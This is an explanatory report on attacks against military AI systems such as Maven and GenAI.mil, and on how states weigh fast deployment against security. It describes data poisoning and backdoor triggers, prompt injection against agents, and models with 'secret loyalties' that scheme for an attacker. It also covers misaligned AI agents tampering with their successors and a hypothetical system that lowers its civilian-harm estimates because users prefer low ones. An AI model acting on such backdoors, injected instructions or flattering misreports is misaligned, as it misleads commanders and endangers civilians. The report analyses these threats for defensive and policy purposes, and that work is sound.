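# Attacks on Military AI Systems and the Competition Between States over Fast or Secure Deployment

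## Military AI systems and how they can be attacked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from examples, to find targets in drone footage, plan operations, steer uncrewed aircraft and draft staff papers. This gives their opponents a reason to interfere with these systems. Adversarial compromise is an opponent's deliberate interference that makes an AI system give wrong output, leak information or stop working. Counter-AI is the wider term for any digital, electronic or physical measure that one side uses to defeat the other's AI.

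Defenders can make a military AI system harder to compromise, but the work takes months, sometimes more than a year, while troops wait for the system. Governments therefore face a security-speed trade-off, and one that thinks it is in a race may prefer to field the system first and secure it later.

The systems discussed here belong to the United States and its allies, meaning the other members of NATO and close partners such as Australia and Japan. These countries increasingly share software, so a weakness in one country's system may well exist in several. For example, NATO acquired a version of the main American targeting platform in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

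### The systems

That platform is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It is a decision-support system, which combines many data sources and gives commanders assessments, target lists or courses of action. Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written intelligence reports, from more than 150 sources by Palantir's count. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. A user clicks on an object in an image to turn it into a "detection", which moves into a workflow. The software then proposes ways to strike it and suggests which aircraft or gun to use, and the user picks an option, all on the same screen.

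Maven appeals to militaries because it saves labour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces have since used Maven in the war with Iran, and its use is still spreading. Until October 2026, the Marine Corps licence covered only certain commands, on a single secret-level network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the new licence covers the whole service, including reserves, on any network a user is authorised to enter. An intruder could therefore start from any of a larger number of accounts and networks.

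Project Maven began in 2017 as a target recognition tool for imagery, because analysts who watched surveillance video for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things. It has since grown into a larger system that still includes the recognition models. These models, trained on millions of labelled images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

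An autonomous drone steers itself, and may choose its own target, for at least part of its flight. Early versions of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, already steered themselves by comparing the ground below with terrain maps stored in an onboard computer. Engineers wrote the matching procedure by hand, so there was no training data for an enemy to corrupt. Newer drones run learned models on small onboard computers, and an enemy who brings one down may be able to take its computer apart.

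The last kind is the general language model for staff work. GenAI.mil is a Pentagon web portal that offers versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified documents. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) describes how nine writers at XVIII Airborne Corps used the portal to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. A senior official said that more than 2 million people used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

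Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend GenAI.mil for combat. But the targeting system Maven also uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Weaknesses of language models therefore matter for targeting too.

### One system from first data to latest update

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides the life of an AI system into data preparation, development, deployment and operation, and describes attacks at each stage. One example of such a system is a model that recognises vehicles in drone footage.

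Developing a military image-recognition model begins with data collection. People gather footage, draw boxes around objects such as trucks and missile launchers, and label each one. Data poisoning means planting corrupted examples at this stage, either by inserting new images or by changing the labels on existing ones. The attacker may want to make the finished model worse at everything, or wrong only about a few chosen things. Because labelling is expensive, many developers buy datasets or use public ones, and any outside supplier could be a source of poisoned data. Much of a military model's footage also shows the opponent's equipment, which gives the opponent some control over what the model learns from.

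During training, the computer adjusts the model's millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. An attacker can use this process to build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image model return whatever label the attacker picked. The military equivalent might be a vehicle detector that works well on everything except trucks with a particular mark on the roof. The attacker usually needs access twice, first to corrupt the training data and later to show the trigger to the fielded system. The trigger must also be rare in ordinary use, or testers would stumble on it.

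At the delivery stage, contractors assemble the model with software libraries from many sources, and often start from a model that somebody else has trained. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. Some developers' machines installed the malicious package, which collected user names and system files. If the detector is to fly on a drone, engineers must also compress it to fit the onboard computer. Academic studies have shown that compression can switch on a backdoor, so a test of the full-size version would miss it.

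An attacker can steal a finished model by copying its parameter file, extracting it from captured hardware, or querying it many times and training an imitation on its answers. A stolen copy saves development costs and lets the thief practise attacks in private. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO-accredited air power centre, explains that an input designed to fool one model can often fool a different one. Even an imperfect copy may therefore be good enough to practise on.

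Once forces field the detector, an opponent can use an evasion attack, which alters the model's input rather than the model itself. The opponent might change a vehicle's markings, for example, so that the model misclassifies it. Alhajjar describes a weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones and a sensor that mistakes an enemy fighter jet for a bird. Camouflage deceives people in a similar way, but a human observer may not notice anything wrong with the changes that fool a model.

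Electronic attacks interfere with the signals a system receives. Jamming overwhelms a radio link or radar with noise so that no useful signal gets through. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, such as a fake satellite-navigation signal that gives the wrong position. The rest of the system then works correctly, but with false data.

In a prompt injection attack on a language model, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model may follow them. This can happen because the developer's instructions and the documents a user wants summarised reach the model as one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which part has authority. Gemini on GenAI.mil uses stored Google search results to ground its answers, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worry about this material. The risk is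 greater with agents, which are models that can run programs or search databases by themselves. An injected instruction that would make a chatbot write a bad paragraph may make an agent with access to files send them somewhere. Users had built more than 100,000 custom agents on the portal by July 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

Military AI systems can also be attacked through the physical machines they run on. Maven, for example, relies on commercial cloud data centres. An opponent needs no knowledge of AI to bomb a data centre, cut its power or sever its cables.

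After deployment, the vehicle detector becomes less accurate as the enemy repaints trucks or the season changes, so engineers retrain it on recent footage. Each update gives attackers another chance to compromise the model through its data, training or delivery, and the new data comes from an active war zone.

Smith and Ingram think that, for an attacker who already has access to the network, ordinary computer intrusion is often a more practical way to attack the AI part of a system than the mathematical methods common in the academic literature. Access to a classified military network is hard to get, so evasion and spoofing remain useful, since they require only access to the scene in front of the sensor.

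### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort attacks by the system property they break. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information in the system, including the model's parameters. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its output to suit themselves. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Vassilev and colleagues use the same division but write "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", the usual term in computer security.

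| Attack | Where it enters | What the attacker must reach | What mainly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data collection, updates | Part of the training data | Integrity, or availability if the model becomes useless |
| Backdoor | Training, delivery | Training data or parameters, then the input that carries the trigger | Integrity |
| Evasion attack | Fielding | The object or scene before the sensor | Integrity |
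| Prompt injection | Fielding | Text that the model will read | Any of the three |
| Model theft | Delivery, fielding | The model's files, its hardware, or repeated queries | Confidentiality |
| Jamming | Fielding | The airwaves around a sensor or radio | Availability |
| Spoofing | Fielding | The signal that a sensor receives | Integrity |
| Physical attack on computing sites | Any stage | Buildings, power, cables | Availability |

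Availability failures are usually obvious. When a screen goes blank, staff know they have lost the system and go back to slower methods. An integrity failure can go unnoticed for weeks while everyone trusts the output.

### Attack, error and misalignment

AI systems also fail without being attacked. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the classic case of a tank detector that is trained on winter or European scenes and then used in a desert. NIST's terminology does not cover such inaccuracy because it is not deliberate.

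A misaligned model pursues an objective that differs from what its operators want, even though no outsider has tampered with it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Another example would be a system that lowers its estimates of civilian harm because its users prefer low ones.

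These failures can look identical on the screen. A yellow box around a school bus may come from bad training data, an odd learned preference or enemy action. The cause may not matter to the person deciding on the strike, but it matters to the people who maintain the system. An ordinary error rate, once measured, holds roughly steady while conditions stay the same. An opponent, however, searches for the cases in which the model does worst and produces more of them, so a detector that is right 99 times in 100 on a test range can be wrong nearly every time against someone who has studied it. Alhajjar similarly notes that the odd patterns that fool image models are very unlikely to occur by chance, but an opponent with time and motive can design them.

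### How a corrupted input reaches a human decision

The IAPS memo describes a targeting session in which everything works. Analysts ask a decision-support system to find and rank targets in an area. Its agents combine intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. Each entry in the resulting list comes with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. One analyst picks a high-priority entry and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system reports that the weapon now available has a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk to civilians against the chance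 that the target escapes.

Suppose the opponent wrote the social media posts and parked decoy vehicles under nets at the site. The posts and the satellite image agree, so they look like independent evidence, although the opponent produced both. Confidence goes up and the entry rises on the list. The strike options, the choice of weapon and the revised estimate of harm all depend on the assumption that the target is real. The commander and the lawyer may carefully discuss the blast radius, but their discussion will rest on a false premise introduced several steps earlier.

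The opposite attack is harder to catch. If altered markings keep the system from recognising a real missile launcher, the launcher never appears on the list, so nobody reviews it.

Palantir responds to concerns about AI targeting by saying that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. Human review is a real safeguard, because an analyst can open the sources behind an entry and question them, but how much it protects depends on the time available. Tom's Hardware reports a claim by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, a team of 20 working only on reviews would have 72 seconds for each recommendation. The hourly figure is Maven's capacity, and analysts may work far more slowly in practice.

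Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done it, and that image models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Both weaknesses make an attack more likely to succeed.

### What security work consists of

Checking data means finding out where each batch came from, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. Nobody can inspect millions of images, so teams check samples, search for anomalies and trace suppliers. For models and libraries from outside, Smith and Ingram recommend trial runs on isolated machines and digital signatures, which confirm that a file is the one its maker released. A signed model may still have been trained on corrupted data.

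A red team is a friendly team that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Smith and Ingram observe that most tools for red-teaming AI examine the model alone and leave out the sensors, networks and servers around it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that hidden behaviours can survive red-teaming. A team that doesn't know the trigger may never try it.

Test and evaluation is the official process of checking that a system works as intended, including under attack. In one approach that Smith and Ingram describe, testers examine how well the AI withstands manipulated inputs, how secure the surrounding software is, and how performance changes between the laboratory and a contested environment. Measuring that change requires field exercises with real sensors and someone playing the enemy. A major update can make some of the results obsolete.

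A cryptographer can sometimes prove that a cipher is secure under stated assumptions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use. Defenders adopt measures because the measures seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Securing a system therefore has no natural end point, and someone has to decide when it is secure enough.

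The US military makes that decision through an authorization to operate, the formal security approval a system needs before it may run on a network. An authorizing official reviews the evidence and accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency held this role for Maven until a March 2026 memo ordered its transfer to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Approvals can take up to 18 months, according to Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley*. The department is reviewing the process to speed it up and is testing AI agents that fill in the compliance documents. If most of the 18 months goes on paperwork, the agents could save a lot of time with little loss of security, but they do not shorten field tests or find backdoors.

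## Strategic arguments for attacking a rival's military AI

Deciding when a system is secure enough requires some idea of who would attack it and what they would gain. Strategists have offered several answers, nearly all based on incentives. Such arguments can establish that a rival would have a reason to attack, but not how often rivals attack.

### Dependence and cost

The simplest argument is that AI becomes a more valuable target as armed forces come to depend on it. Spending is a rough measure of how quickly that dependence is growing. Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) puts global military spending on AI at an estimated $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that the potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. "Potential value" includes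 money that the department may never spend, and both sets of figures end in 2023.

Spending on AI is a poor measure of how much a military depends on it. An attacker cares whether a unit could still do its job if the software failed. A headquarters that does with 20 people what once took 2,000 can't quickly return to the old method unless it keeps spare staff and still rehearses that method. Those precautions make it a less rewarding target, however much it has spent on AI.

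Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare AI with air power, because aircraft have to return to airfields and AI has to run in data centres, and an enemy can attack either. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers. In it, each side in an arms race can get ahead by building up its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, or by degrading the other side's. They assume that AI will become an instrument of national power, and they leave poisoned training data for a later version of the model. Their argument is therefore a reason to attack a rival's AI, but not a reason to tamper with an AI model rather than cut off its power.

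A second argument is that attacking an AI system often takes less money and expertise than designing and training one. Saltini (2024) makes this point in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. Defense is also difficult because making a model more robust often makes it perform worse, and fixing one weakness may enlarge another. She expects such attacks to appeal to weaker states and armed groups that could never match Western forces directly.

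Comparing the price of an attack with the price of its target can mislead, though, because an attacker also has to weigh the chance of success and the damage that would follow. The cost of an attack varies enormously. Painting a pattern on a truck requires only paint, while altering drone images inside a classified network requires months of intrusion and may use up a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Saltini offers no figures. One of her own examples, North Korea, also counts against the argument. It has capable hackers and little money, but she reports that it uses them mainly for espionage and financial crime.

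### One model, many users

Ordinary hacking is hard to scale because an intelligence service that wants to get into a thousand different programs must find a flaw in each while the makers keep patching. Banerjee and Aarne imagine how a shared AI model could change that in a scenario set in late 2028, when AI coding agents write roughly 95 percent of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese operatives break into one AI developer, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public code libraries with examples that will pass the filter. The next version of the agent writes normal software for most customers but adds subtle security bugs when it detects signs of an American project, such as a naming style that only federal contractors use. This single operation gives the operatives a way into banks, industrial controls and military systems.

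The scenario is fictional, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge a weakness in this kind of attack. An outsider who poisons public data can't control whether the examples survive filtering, whether the developer selects them, or whether they have the intended effect. They call this "spray and pray". Experimenters have planted backdoors with as few as 250 malicious documents, but they controlled what went into the training data.

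Wide use of a model also has drawbacks for the attacker. More people examine the model, and one discovery can end the attacker's access to every system that uses it. The trigger also needs to be rare, which makes it harder to reach many targets. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker could require two triggers together, such as an American coding style and the name of a particular company. This makes the backdoor harder to find but reduces the number of places where it works.

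### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between two aims an attacker may have. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion leaves it capable but makes it serve the attacker.

They describe three forms of subversion, which differ mostly in how hard they are to detect. Evaluators should catch a systematic political bias fairly easily, because the model displays it whenever anyone asks about a sensitive subject. Backdoors, such as one that makes a drone fail to engage anything carrying a certain visual marker, are harder to find. They worry most about "secret loyalties", in which a model schemes on the attacker's behalf in many situations without needing a trigger, though they think current models lack the abilities this would take.

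An outsider can try to plant these behaviours through the public text and code used in early training. The later training data, which shapes how a model responds to users, is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider. An insider can also study the data filters and design examples that pass them. An intruder might also replace the finished model with a poisoned copy, although a developer who checks the digital signatures on the model's files should notice the swap.

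Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because states have money, skilled staff and a record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial equipment. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, with terrorists less likely to succeed. They also include misaligned AI agents, which could tamper with their successors while helping to train them. They leave out criminals because ransomware is more profitable.

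In a footnote, they concede that states are unlikely to put substantial resources into sabotage at AI's current level of capability. They see no urgent race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and they don't think AI plays a key part in developing weapons yet. Performance tests would also expose a degraded model fairly quickly. They expect states to become more interested in sabotage once AI is central to weapons and their development. The use of Maven in the war with Iran suggests that AI is already starting to become central to targeting, though the footnote concerns the most advanced general models and Maven is a much larger assembly of software.

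### Deniability and doubt

An attack that looks like an ordinary fault is easy to deny. Drawing partly on an expert workshop, Kunertova (2026) warns in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that interference becomes difficult to distinguish from failure as AI-enabled systems grow more complex. Deniability matters to states because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, those caught attacking American companies face diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation.

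Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is a precedent from outside AI. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes how the worm made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts, damaging them without destroying them outright, while the control panel hid the change. The worm went undetected for 17 months.

Deniability has drawbacks, however. If engineers mistake a backdoor for an ordinary fault, they will retrain the model, which may remove it. An attack that nobody notices also can't force a concession, because the victim doesn't know that anyone is making a demand. Repeated failures raise suspicion too, especially if a detector keeps failing against only one army's trucks.

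Attackers may benefit even when the victim discovers the attack. In the 2028 scenario, the AI company discovers the compromised agent after nine months. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work. Similarly, a military that finds a backdoor in one detector might stop trusting its other detectors, even though they are all sound. Militaries can distrust AI even without enemy action. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the commander of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command publicly declined to rely on AI programs to analyse drone video because they weren't consistently accurate.

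A rival can't easily exploit an opponent's trust in its military AI and destroy that trust at the same time. A rival with a working backdoor wants the opponent to keep using the system without questioning it, while a rival without one gains from rumours that a backdoor exists. A modest amount of doubt may even help the defender, because officers who cross-check the system's output catch more errors, whether deliberate or accidental. Cross-checking takes time, however, so the attacker's gain depends on how much the defender needs to act quickly.

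### Alliances

An alliance gives an attacker more points of entry. Lin-Greenberg notes that a system used across an alliance may learn from data that several countries supply. If an attacker corrupts one country's images of missile sites, every model trained on the shared collection may learn to overlook such sites or to mistake civilian buildings for them. Members also protect their networks to different standards. A sensible attacker targets the member with the weakest protection, and heavier spending by the others does little to prevent this.

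This argument assumes that allies share data freely, but Lin-Greenberg also explains why they often don't. Raw images and intercepted signals can reveal how good a country's sensors are, so governments often share finished reports instead. During the Vietnam War, American officials hesitated to share intelligence with South Vietnam because they feared that communist sympathisers would pass it to the enemy. Such caution keeps a poisoned dataset from spreading between allies, but it also leaves them with fewer training examples and less accurate models. An attack may now spread more easily through shared software. NATO has acquired a version of Maven, so a flaw in the product could affect a multinational headquarters even if no member shared its own data.

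An enemy can also target people. Officers in a multinational headquarters often know little about their allies' procedures, so a faked order is more likely to fool them. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2019 case in which criminals cloned the voice of a British energy executive and got an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. An enemy could imitate a commander in the same way, or circulate a fake recording of a head of government questioning the alliance.

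Distrust between allies is itself a gain for the attacker. If investigators trace poisoned images to one member of an alliance, the others have a reason to withhold their own data and to hesitate when that member's system reports an attack. Because AI speeds up operations, they also have less time to argue about it. Lin-Greenberg thinks different attitudes toward AI would make this worse, and cites a 2018 survey in which 13 percent of respondents in Japan and 17 percent in South Korea trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. The survey polled the general public before chatbots became widespread, so it is weak evidence about officers who use targeting software today. He thinks allies can overcome all of these problems, since they have shared secrets and adopted new technology together before.

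### When to use a hidden weakness

A rival that has found or planted a weakness has to decide when to use it, because an attack may reveal it. Waiting is also risky, since the defender may fix the flaw without knowing that anyone had found it. Axelrod and Iliev built a small mathematical model of this choice for computer attacks in general, and it fits AI well.

The model uses three main quantities. The stakes, *s*, are how much an attack would be worth now. The attacker knows the current stakes and how likely various stakes are in future, but not when they will come up. Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the weakness will still work next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next period if the attacker leaves it alone.

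The attacker's policy is a threshold, *T*: use the weakness whenever the stakes reach *T*, and otherwise wait. *G(T)* is the average gain on the occasions when the attacker does use it. A discount factor, *w*, makes next year's gains worth a little less than this year's. If *V* is the total value of the weakness to its owner, an attack now yields *G(T)* plus a possible future value of *wSV*, whereas waiting yields only *wPV*. Axelrod and Iliev weight each outcome by its probability and solve for *V*:

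V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

A backdoor in a language model that the military will soon replace might have a persistence of only 0.1 over a year. A flaw in a fielded sensor, such as a pattern its recognition software cannot detect, might have a persistence of 0.9 because replacing the sensor takes years. These weaknesses are illustrative, but the numbers follow Axelrod and Iliev's example. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. The discount factor is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence.

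For the sensor with a threshold of 3, the attacker acts on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average when it acts, so the numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is (1 − 0.81) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.46, which gives a value of about 6.52. The other thresholds give the following results.

| Attack when stakes are at least | Value of the backdoor (P = 0.1) | Value of the sensor flaw (P = 0.9) |
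|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.66** | 5.88 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 6.32 |
| 3 | 3.19 | **6.52** |
| 4 | 2.68 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 3.88 |

The owner of the backdoor should use it at once, even for a trivial gain, because it will probably be gone next year. The owner of the sensor flaw should wait for a roll of 3 or higher. Unlike greater persistence, greater stealth favors early use. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7, because an attacker who expects to go undetected loses little by starting early.

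Payoffs set by rolling a die understate how much more a war matters than a quiet year. Axelrod and Iliev suggest payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 as more realistic for international politics. With these payoffs in the same formula, the advice about the backdoor doesn't change, but the owner of the sensor flaw should now wait for a payoff of at least 16, which comes up one year in three.

Frequent replacement of models, such as the Pentagon's aim of fielding new commercial ones within 30 days of their release, could push attackers to use a backdoor early, even for a small gain, before an update removes it. It would also make each backdoor less valuable to them. Both effects depend on the replacement removing the backdoor. A new model trained on the same poisoned data may inherit it, and the backdoor would then last much longer than the update schedule suggests.

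Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several real cases. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, any of which somebody might have patched, so its persistence was probably low. It was also built to hide, and the stakes were high, so the model favours prompt use, which is apparently what happened. This match is only weak support for the model, because the estimates were judgements made after the event. Chinese espionage seems to start at surprisingly low stakes, and Axelrod and Iliev infer that China may have expected low persistence or high stealth. If the estimates can be adjusted this freely, the model could explain almost anything. It also leaves out the opponent's moves and treats each period's stakes as independent of the last, although stakes tend to rise in a crisis.

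For a defender, a year without attacks is poor evidence that a military AI system is safe, because a patient attacker who had found a weakness that will last would also wait to use it.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists extend the case for attack from AI that armed forces already use to AI that a rival is still building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might invent weapons that cancelled its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A state that built it and lost control might bring disaster on everyone. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. The paper argues that because every state can foresee this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. It calls the resulting standoff mutual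 assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalating attacks. A state begins with espionage to identify targets, then moves to covert sabotage. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, tamper with a model or its data, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling and power, then missile strikes on data centres, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer some protection, but construction could take three to five times as long as usual, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

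MAIM depends on data centres remaining vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want superpowers to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also want AI companies to prevent terrorists and small hostile states from stealing their models. Companies would then have the unusual goal of keeping out minor powers while remaining vulnerable to major ones.

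Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but they can't detect a better algorithm that way. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong and comparatively cheap model. A state might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or attack a harmless cloud-computing project. If each side also fears that the other will attack on suspicion alone, it has a reason to strike first.

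In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Other critics doubt that one country could get far enough ahead to justify an attack, or fear that the decisive stage would last only days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to react.

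Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also say that most projections have the decisive stage lasting months or years. They reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation because sabotage under MAIM comes before the threat matures and works even if nobody learns who was responsible. A rival determined to continue would, in their view, have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

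The reply is persuasive about sabotage as prevention, because a ruined training run sets a rival back even if the rival doesn't know who ruined it. It is less persuasive about sabotage as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early attacks to signal that a rival has crossed a line, but a rival that blames a software bug will miss the signal. The covert methods that cause the least diplomatic trouble are also the easiest to mistake for accidents. Open attacks would avoid this confusion but carry a greater risk of war.

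Mueller and Mazarr, two of the three RAND critics, have also worked on alternatives that would reduce vulnerability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. The dispute concerns civilian data centres, but it also matters to armed forces. The Pentagon gets its language models from companies that train them in such centres, so a degraded training run could leave its users with a slightly worse chatbot.

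### Escalation near nuclear command

An attacker could also start a war it did not want. Saltini is most concerned about nuclear command, control and communications, which comprises the sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order a response. Nuclear states have been reluctant to put AI into the critical parts of this system, but conventional surveillance that uses AI may still feed information into it. If an intruder corrupts that surveillance, leaders could wrongly conclude that an enemy is preparing to attack, and respond.

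She adds that the prospect of such deception might tempt one side to strike pre-emptively. Failures could also spread through closely networked conventional forces until a state could no longer defend itself by ordinary means. In an extreme case, it might then consider a limited nuclear strike.

Saltini presents these as possibilities and does not estimate their likelihood. Kunertova, by contrast, concludes that the use of military AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, since leaders respond mainly to physical damage and casualties. The two positions are compatible because Kunertova is describing how leaders react to an actual AI-enabled attack, while Saltini fears that corrupted data will make them believe in an attack that has not happened.

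An attacker has good reason to avoid nuclear warning systems, because a false alarm would endanger its own cities. But it can avoid them only if it knows which systems they are. An intruder who means to blind a conventional radar may not realise that the radar's data also goes to nuclear commanders. Defenders who find the intruder can't be sure whether the intrusion is espionage, a mistake or the start of a nuclear strike.

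### Cheaper ways to the same end

A state that wants to disable a rival's military AI may still decide against tampering with the model, because it would first need to know which model the rival uses, where the training data comes from, what the sensor can see and when the next update is due. Much of this information is secret, and an update can make it obsolete. Banerjee and Aarne note that even rich states have a limited supply of zero-days and may not want to use them on lower-priority targets.

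The attacker also can't easily check that the attack has worked. A satellite can photograph the damage from an air strike, but a model corrupted by data poisoning sits on a classified network, and the only sure test is to show it the trigger, which risks exposing the attack. A stolen copy of the model would help, but stealing it is another operation that could fail.

Jamming needs less preparation because it requires knowledge of the opponent's radio frequencies but not of its software. The operator can also often see a drone lose its link. States can attack physically as well, and Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's use of drones against data centres. A bribed analyst could copy out the target list, and might be easier to recruit than an engineer with access to the training data.

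The alternatives to tampering with a model also have limits. Jamming is obvious, so the victim switches to a backup. Bombing a data centre is an act of war, and a bribed analyst can confess. Tampering looks better when the two sides are still at peace, or when the attacker wants the opponent to keep trusting a system that gives wrong results.

Attackers can also combine these methods. A drone that loses contact with its operator because of jamming may have to rely on its onboard recognition model, and a decoy can then fool the model with no operator to catch the error. A general planning an offensive could count on the jammer and the decoy after testing both on a range, but not on a backdoor that nobody has been able to test, though it might help.

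## What governments and armed forces have written about attacking AI

Military writers in China and the United States publicly discuss how to defeat an opponent's AI, and many also worry about their own side's AI. Most of this writing is newspaper commentaries, journal articles and opinion pieces, ranging from nearly official to purely personal. Very little of it is doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should fight.

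### Chinese writings on defeating an opponent's AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call their goal for AI "intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last of three steps. The PLA first acquires modern weapons in large numbers, then connects them digitally, then uses AI to manage the large amount of information this produces and to speed up decisions. Xi Jinping has made intelligentization a priority. However, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. Bresnick thinks the PLA keeps its definitions vague on purpose. Outsiders therefore rely on less authoritative texts,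 especially the newspaper PLA Daily.

The Washington Times (2019) quoted Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University as writing that war was shifting from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition". He was mostly interested in predicting the course of a battle faster than the enemy.

A PLA Daily series of May 2025 went further and described how to break the enemy's algorithms. Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham summarise it in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). The concept has three targets, and the PLA Daily writers recommend hitting them all at once:

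- **Data.** Forces feed in junk data and corrupted examples. They also use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and even imitate its engine vibration.
- **Algorithms.** Forces craft inputs that exploit a model's weak spots, or disturb its "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches.
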